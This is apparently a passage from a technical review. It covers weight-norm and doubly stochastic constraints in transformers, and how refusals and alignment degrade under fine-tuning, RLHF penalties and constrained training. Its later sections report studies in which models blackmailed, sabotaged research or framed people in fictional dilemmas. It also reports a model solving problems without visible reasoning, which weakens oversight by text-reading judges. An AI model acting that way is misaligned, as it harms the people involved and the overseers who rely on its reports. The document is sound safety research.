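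Limiting the weights only at the start of training is not enough to control the final bound. LipsFormer, a design from 2023, normalises the weights before training but does not constrain them afterwards. Newhouse and colleagues' version finished training with a bound of about 10¹³⁰ and an accuracy of 30.1%.

The networks with bounds of 10 and 10²⁶⁴ both used spectral normalisation with a quick estimate of each norm, rather than the capping method with the proof. Their weights exceeded the chosen limits by around 10%, so those limits were not strict invariants in these two runs.

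### How the bound reaches 10²⁶⁴

The bounds of successive blocks multiply, but a fixed factor per block would not produce such a number from 24 blocks with matrices of norm 16. Half of the blocks are small two-layer networks. With both matrices at the norm limit, such a block has a bound of 16 × 16/1.13 ≈ 227, where 1.13 comes from the scaling of the activation function. Averaging the block's output with its input reduces the factor to (23 + 227)/24 ≈ 10.4. Together, the twelve blocks of this kind contribute a factor of about 10¹².

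The other twelve blocks are attention blocks, whose sensitivity depends on the size of their inputs. If the inputs have size at most a and all the block's matrices have norm 16, the sensitivity is bounded by 16⁴a². In the first attention block a is 1, which gives a factor of about 2,700 after averaging. But a can grow about 47-fold with each pair of blocks. By the twelfth attention block it could be as large as 10¹⁸, which would make that block's factor alone about 10⁴⁰. Multiplying all the factors gives roughly 10²⁷⁴. This estimate only approximates the published 10²⁶⁴ because it leaves out two scale settings that also affect the result.

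With a limit of 1, the activations cannot grow this way. Each block's bound stays near 1, and most of the final bound of 10 comes from the network multiplying its output scores by 8.

The calculation assumes the worst case at every step. To reach the bound, an input would have to point in exactly the direction that the first matrix stretches most, come out in the direction that the second stretches most, and so on through the whole network. Real text produced far smaller activations, with a maximum of 160 across a batch of 393,000 tokens in the network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴. Some of the difference from NanoGPT's maximum of 148,480 must come from other design choices, since a second baseline without weight limits reached only 1,464.

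The bound is proven for every possible input, but it is useless as a certificate. If the top score leads by 0.5, the certified radius is on the order of 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in float32 is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate covers no altered input that float32 can represent. The small activations were measured on one batch. They suggest that such a network might run well in low precision, but they don't prove that every input produces small activations.

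The bound of 10 is a meaningful guarantee, but a weak one for text. A token enters the network as a list of numbers whose root mean square is at most 1. Replacing one word with another can therefore change the input by up to 2, and the bound allows the output scores to change by up to 20. This does not guarantee that the network will predict the same next word after a single word changes, and enforcing the bound nearly halves the accuracy.

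### Several streams through one network

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has tested a different constraint on much larger models. It concerns the residual connection, the step x + block(x) that lets an early signal reach the last layer unchanged. Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and co-authors introduced in 2024, replace the single running list x by several parallel ones, called streams. There are usually four, and each layer mixes them:

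x_new = Hx + (the block's output, shared out among the streams)

The network computes the 4×4 mixing matrix H from the current input, so H differs from token to token. Each later layer multiplies an early signal by its own mixing matrix, and nothing keeps the product of these matrices from growing.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed this growth in a model with 27 billion weights. They measured the gain, defined as the largest absolute row sum of the product for forward signals and the largest absolute column sum for backward gradients. The gain peaked at about 3,000, and the loss jumped around step 12,000.

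Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is doubly stochastic. Multiplying by such a matrix replaces each stream with a weighted average of all the streams and never makes a vector longer.

Products of these matrices keep the property. Let **1** be the vector of ones, so that rows adding up to 1 means H**1** = **1**. If G is another such matrix, then GH**1** = G**1** = **1**, and the same argument works for the columns. The entries of GH are sums of products of non-negative numbers, so they are non-negative too. A signal can therefore pass through any number of mixing matrices without growing, and the average over the streams stays the same. (This average stays constant from layer to layer,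 whereas the conservation laws of gradient flow concern weights that change from update to update.)

To compute H, the network first produces an unconstrained matrix and takes the exponential of each entry to make them all positive. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. If the positive matrix has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), then after one round the rows add up to 1 but the columns add up to 0.90 and 1.10. After two rounds, the column sums are 0.99 and 1.01. The limit has rows (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔). With infinitely many rounds, the property would hold by construction, but Xie and colleagues stop after 20.

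In the 27-billion-weight model, mHC reduced the maximum gain from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6 and removed the jump in the loss. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual connection. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8%, unconstrained hyper-connections 48.9% and mHC 51.0%. Most of this improvement therefore came from the extra streams, which helped even when training was unstable, while the constraint mainly made training more stable.

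Xie and colleagues report that mHC with four streams adds 6.7% to training time after extensive engineering, but they don't state the baseline. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, take the baseline to be unconstrained hyper-connections. If so, mHC would add more than 6.7% to the training time of an ordinary transformer.

### What twenty rounds leave uncorrected

If every matrix were exactly doubly stochastic, the gain would be 1, not 1.6. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, attribute the difference to stopping the corrections early. Each round corrects the rows last, so the row sums are exact (apart from rounding) and only the column sums are off. The gain for forward signals therefore stays at 1, but gradients can grow in the backward pass.

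The 1.6 may also understate the problem, because Xie and colleagues averaged the matrices over all tokens in a sequence before measuring them. A column sum that is too high for one token can cancel one that is too low for another. Yang and Gao instead recorded the matrices for each token in models they had trained. Column sums were off by up to 100% in single matrices and up to 220% in the product over 24 layers.

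The algorithm converges slowly when a matrix contains both very large and very small entries, as easily happens when the entries are exponentials. In about 28% of the matrices that Yang and Gao measured, the largest entry was at least 10¹³ times the smallest. They also give a 3×3 example of this kind in which the column sums are still about 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 after 20 rounds.

These errors show that mHC does not enforce its stated property, but they are small compared with the problem it was meant to solve. A column sum 220% too high is 3.2, about a thousandth of the gain that Xie and colleagues saw without the constraint. Yang and Gao's largest model had 0.36 billion weights and trained on only 1.3 billion tokens, so we cannot infer from their figures how far DeepSeek's models deviate. But they found larger errors in the 24-layer model than in a 6-layer one, which is a reason to measure deeper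 models token by token.

Their alternative, mHC-lite, needs no repeated correction. A permutation matrix only reorders the streams, and a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. With two streams there are two permutations, "keep" and "swap", and

H = a × keep + (1 − a) × swap

has rows (a, 1 − a) and (1 − a, a), which is doubly stochastic for every a between 0 and 1. With four streams there are 24 permutations. The network computes 24 positive weights that add up to 1, so the property holds by construction. In Yang and Gao's tests, mHC-lite reached about the same loss as mHC and trained faster than unconstrained hyper-connections, even without specialised code.

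Even this exactness holds only for real numbers. *cmHC* (2026), a study from China Telecom and several partners, reports that its exactly constructed matrices deviated slightly from double stochasticity after conversion to low precision.

### Cheaper constructions

The number of permutations grows from 24 for four streams to 40,320 for eight. Several papers from 2026 avoid this growth. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) describes every doubly stochastic n×n matrix exactly with (n − 1)² free numbers, the smallest possible count, which is 9 for four streams and 49 for eight. *go-mHC* (Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan, 2026) gives another exact construction, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of streams. It has a setting that trades speed against the range of matrices it can produce, and was tested in a language model with 30 million weights.

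*Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Wang and Qiu, 2026) keeps DeepSeek's definition of H but computes it differently. For four streams, the problem reduces to minimising a convex function of three variables, which Newton's method does in a few steps. On large batches, the paper's program ran more than 20 times as fast as open-source alternatives and produced far more accurate row and column sums, so enforcing the constraint more accurately need not be slower.

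### Whether the streams mix at all

The constraint also limits what the extra streams can do. Li and colleagues split the streams into their average and their differences from it. A doubly stochastic matrix leaves the average unchanged but usually shrinks the differences. With four streams and no entry below 0.02, each layer shrinks the differences by at least 8%, so at most 0.92³⁰ ≈ 8% of their original size is left after 30 layers. Among matrices without negative entries, only permutations avoid this loss, and they reorder the streams without mixing them.

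Networks trained under the constraint may hardly mix their streams. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) examined a model with 0.75 billion weights and 28 layers under three versions of the constraint. In each, the learned matrices stayed close to the identity, with typical diagonal entries between 0.9 and 1. They suggest that this happens because more mixing would erase the differences between streams. Their own constraint allows negative entries but keeps the row and column sums at 1 and the largest stretch factor at 1. The matrices can then mix streams without shrinking the differences between them, and products of these matrices keep the same properties.

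DeepSeek's model seems to have behaved differently. Li and colleagues point out that many entries in its averaged matrices lay between 0.05 and 0.5. But mixing may matter less than the name "hyper-connections" suggests. *cmHC* compared several designs in a model with 0.36 billion weights. The loss on held-out web text was 3.244 with one stream, 3.191 with four streams that never mixed, and 3.192 with mHC.

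*cmHC* proposes a method that forces some mixing in the first few layers by blending every permutation with a more uniform matrix. In the same test, this method reached 3.190, which is indistinguishable from the result for unmixed streams given the variation between runs. At six billion weights, it finished 0.002 below mHC. The study also includes a model with 300 billion weights, the largest test of an exact constraint of this kind in these papers. The reported advantage over mHC there was 0.016, but it was measured at step 2,000, and early leads can be misleading. In one of the study's smaller comparisons, unconstrained hyper-connections learned fastest for the first 4,000 steps and then fell behind.

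### Orthogonal weights for transformers

An orthogonality constraint would go further than a limit on the norm, because it fixes every stretch factor at 1. *Modular Manifolds*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, proposes a version of Muon that restricts each weight matrix to the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. The optimiser looks for the best update of limited spectral norm along the surface of this set, then moves the result back onto the set. LipNeXt's optimiser does much the same by a different method. The article gives several reasons for such constraints, including that the matrices behave more predictably and Lipschitz guarantees become easier. It also outlines how to combine the constraints of separate layers into one for the whole network.

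The evidence so far comes from small models. According to an unofficial summary, *Modular Manifold (#LLM)* (2025), the method was more accurate than AdamW in small-scale experiments, and the stretch factors stayed close to 1.

*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* tested weight constraints on GPT-2 and found that the choice of constraint can decide whether training works. The best configuration used orthonormal columns in the attention layers and a second constraint, DGram, in the other blocks. Training diverged when the two were swapped or when DGram was used everywhere, even though the weights satisfied their constraints at every step. A plausible cause is that DGram let the stretch factors in the attention layers grow until each token attended almost entirely to one other token.

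### Adoption in production models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the V4 series, DeepSeek's successor to V3, uses both mHC and Muon. The series keeps the 20 rounds of Sinkhorn–Knopp, so the constraint is still approximate. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek says it uses mHC to keep signal propagation stable, and Muon to speed up convergence and make training more stable. It does not give robustness or safety as a reason for either.

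Training a model with Muon doesn't by itself limit the weights. Without weight decay or capping, each step can add η to the norm, so 100,000 steps at η = 0.001 could add 100. The limit of 1/λ holds only for matrices trained with weight decay, and developers have to recompute it if λ changes.

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with MuonClip, a variant of Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Newhouse and colleagues describe MuonClip as a way to stop attention scores from exploding by constraining the query and key matrices directly. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so scaling both matrices by 0.9 lowers every score by 19%. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that an enforced Lipschitz bound might prevent loss spikes at this scale more directly, but their largest model had less than a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K2.

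None of the constraints in these large models bounds how much the output can change when the input changes. mHC constrains only the path that carries signals past the blocks. The blocks themselves, which contain nearly all the weights, can still amplify a small change in the text by any amount. MuonClip limits attention scores, but a network with moderate scores can still give any answer. As with the image classifiers, even a tight Lipschitz bound would not determine which answers the model gives. With exact arithmetic and an exact construction such as mHC-lite, a developer could retrain a model to reverse all its answers while keeping each mixing matrix doubly stochastic after every update.

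## What happens to trained behaviour when large models are updated

The behaviour people most want a language model to keep, such as refusing to help with a violent crime, has no formal specification. Verification requires a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and nobody has written either for "harmful request" and "safe answer". A question about drug doses may be routine from a nurse and alarming from someone else, and it can be phrased in countless ways. A program can enforce a narrow rule, such as never printing a certain phone number, by checking every answer before sending it, but a list of forbidden strings cannot define what a model should refuse. Developers therefore measure refusals on sample requests and use training methods that discourage unwanted changes but do not rule them out.

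### Guarantees from samples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a typical measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on a fixed list that get an unsafe answer. A second language model, called the judge, labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The definition is exact, but it covers only the requests on the list, and any mistakes by the judge affect the result.

Suppose a model refuses all 300 requests in a random sample. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million requests without a failure. The bound also holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the sample, so it may not hold for requests deliberately worded to get harmful answers.

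Each update produces a new model, so earlier test results no longer apply. To be 95% confident that the failure rate stayed below 0.1% after every one of 1,000 updates, a tester would need about 9,900 faultless answers per update, or about ten million in total. If the results influence later training, each round also needs new test requests. A locally invariant domain would make the repeated tests unnecessary, but in the experiments with language models, such domains covered only a classifier added on top of the model.

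### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both for one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data held GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%.

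The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using 200 updates for each version. They trained most of them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each released weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin trainable matrices.

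The table gives the percentage of 288 harmful requests that the models complied with. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if this figure rose by at least 10 percentage points. The number of fine-tuned versions in each group is in brackets.

| Model | Before | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 (9) | 0.3–1.4 (6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 (9) | 1.4–3.8 (6) |
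| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 (9) | 21.9–28.1 (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 (4) | 1.7–15.3 (11) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 11.8–47.6 (10) | 0.3–8.3 (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 13.2–35.8 (7) | 0.7–11.1 (8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 (9) | 0.3–1.0 (6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 (9) | 0.3–2.8 (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 (9) | – |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 (9) | – |

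LoRA leaves every released weight unchanged, so this is another case where a weight property holds while behaviour changes. The change can also be fast. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 25 updates and by 22 points at the end.

Whether refusal weakened depended partly on the training data. General instructions and coding tasks usually weakened it. School mathematics (the GSM8K dataset) weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, and medical exam questions didn't weaken it in any of the models. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals after GSM8K training in Cao and colleagues' runs. The training settings may explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety.

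With all other settings identical, changing the random seed shifted results by up to 26 points. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds weakened refusal and others did not.

Models that take spoken input have the same weakness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three of them. After training on specially selected harmless audio, their rate of unsafe answers rose from single digits to as much as 87%. None of these experiments covers the largest models in use in late 2026. The Qwen3 results show no clear trend with size, because the 14-billion-weight model was sometimes worse than the 8-billion-weight one.

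### What changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests more often because its activations no longer distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. They trained the probes on each original model, froze them and applied them to the fine-tuned versions.

At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions. A few tokens later, just before the answer began, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. For example, on a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1, a request asking how to rob a bank scored 1.02 just before the answer in the original Llama-3.1-8B. The same request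 scored 0.52 after training on Alpaca, when the model gave instructions, and 1.01 after training on GSM8K, when it still refused.

Some change at this position is normal, because fine-tuning trains the model to begin its answers differently. A probe for request length also got worse there, but its decline tracked the loss of refusal much less closely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reaches the compatible conclusion that fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns the recognition of harm into a refusal.

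A developer could use the frozen probe as a separate filter on requests, since it classified at least 97.7% of them correctly in every version when applied at the end of the request. However, it was less accurate on requests from sources it had not been trained on, and there is no proof that it will still work after the next update.

### Penalties for leaving the reference model

The most common safeguard during training is a penalty on the distance from an earlier model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well under a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences. The objective is

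E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π_θ gives the probability of each answer under the current weights. The reference model π_ref is usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the current model's answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically.

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, a bound of the same form as in differential privacy. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose for most purposes. It also applies only to the ideal solution, which training does not reach exactly.

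Measuring the divergence gives a valid but weak bound for the current weights. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability 0.1%. A divergence of 1 on that request allows the probability to rise to about 22%, and a divergence of 5 allows about 80%. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, so long answers easily reach such values.

Averaging over prompts weakens the bound further. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, an average divergence of 0.01 per answer allows a divergence of 10 on the harmful prompts, which is more than enough to turn a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer into a certainty.

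Developers also have a reason to let the divergence grow. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* defines it, has no divergence term and only makes the training answers more likely.

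### Limits on average cost

*Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a requirement about harm. It trains a second model, the cost model c, on people's judgements of which answers are harmful. Training then maximises the reward subject to

E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where d is a chosen threshold. The program enforces this with Lagrangian training, estimating the average cost from a moving average of recent answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier so that the multiplier always stays positive. As with other Lagrangian methods, weights along the way can violate the requirement.

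Weights that meet the requirement may still produce some very harmful answers, because it limits only the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) applies a stricter standard, under which an answer is safe only if its own cost is at most 0, so the answer with a cost of 50 fails.

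Both standards depend on a learned cost model, which can give a harmful answer a low score. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion weights. But a cost model also assigned those costs, so the result can't reveal harmful answers that the cost model scored too low.

Of these methods, HC-RLHF has the clearest formal claim. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as replacing the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. HC-RLHF builds on the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns a model only if held-out data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the model meets the requirement. A typical guarantee would be that, with 95% confidence, the average cost on prompts from a given source is at most d. The guarantee covers only the returned model, so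 it no longer applies after a customer's first fine-tuning step.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes LARA, a method that avoids updates by keeping the base model's weights frozen and trading reward against cost while the model generates each answer. Training therefore cannot erode the base model's behaviour, but LARA does not help a developer who needs to change the weights.

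### Protecting a refusal direction

Other methods try to keep fine-tuning away from the parts of the model that produce refusals. In 2024 Andy Arditi and co-authors traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Let the unit vector r be that direction, and let a layer with weight matrix W turn its input h into Wh. If training proposes an update Δ, the program can remove the part that would affect r:

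W ← W + (I − rrᵀ)Δ

Since rᵀ(I − rrᵀ) = 0, the row vector rᵀW never changes, apart from rounding, whatever the data, loss or optimiser. So for any fixed h, the layer's output keeps the same component along r.

The model can still stop refusing. Suppose it refuses when the component along r is larger than the component along a perpendicular direction that favours answering. If these are 3 and 2 for some request, the model refuses, but an update that raises the second to 3.5 makes it answer, even though rᵀW is unchanged. Updates to earlier layers can also change h, and with it the component along r.

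RefusalGuard is a recent attempt to preserve the geometry of refusal during fine-tuning, tested on models with 2 to 14 billion weights. When Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned on GSM8K, it preserved safety much better than plain LoRA and stayed competitive in mathematical accuracy. These experiments don't guarantee the same result on every future dataset. Cao and colleagues' probes also suggest that the choice of what to protect matters. A method that protected only the representation of harm at the end of the request would preserve something that fine-tuning left intact anyway.

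### How far trained behaviour carries over

Developers also need good behaviour to extend to situations that training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

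Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind lowered it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues matched that result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

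Training on the advice data also gave better results on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits, so a developer who relied on the test would have overestimated the improvement.

Other experiments used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also reports that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn the content of such a specification.

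Kutasov and colleagues then found, using a smaller model, that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning and that the models trained on the documents stayed ahead. That stage used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so the result shows that good behaviour can survive more safety training, but not whether it survives later training with another purpose, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also say that Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0% on these tests does not guarantee safety in all situations.

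Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a later assessment from the same company, is less favourable. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if the effects of carefully made data can carry over but those of most alignment training do not. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes sampled tests less informative, because a judge that reads only the model's text may miss more of what led to an answer.

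### The dispute over formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that samples are not enough to show that powerful systems are safe. It contends that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety above some threshold of risk. The proposed approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within the world model.

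Revel, the system with a verified fallback controller, has all of these parts on a small scale. Its world model limits how far a disturbance can push the vehicle, and its specification is a set of safe states. Writing the equivalent for a system that talks to millions of people is difficult.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates that one proposal would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on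 AI safety, partly because developers who built only such software would lose to those building general AI.

Supporters reply that the slow adoption of formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because attackers will become more capable and AI will become much better at mathematics. AI has since made proofs about ordinary software far easier to produce, which helps with the verifier but less with the other two parts. A proof checker cannot detect that a specification fails to capture what people mean by harm.

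Max Tegmark describes a different approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. If the code replaces the network, further training cannot invalidate the proof. However, the proof relies on addition having an exact specification, and the method doesn't supply one for refusal.

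Formal limits on what a system can do are more realistic than a formal definition of good judgement. For example, a verified program could stop an AI agent from opening any file outside one folder, whatever the agent's weights, so the limit would hold through every update. The program would not stop the agent from writing something harmful inside the folder.

Tegmark also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the law on medicines. Regulators approve medicines on statistical evidence from trials, so sampled tests of a model might satisfy such a rule. However, a medicine's formula stays the same after approval, whereas 200 updates raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from under 1% to as much as 84%. The rule would therefore have to specify which updates require a new test.
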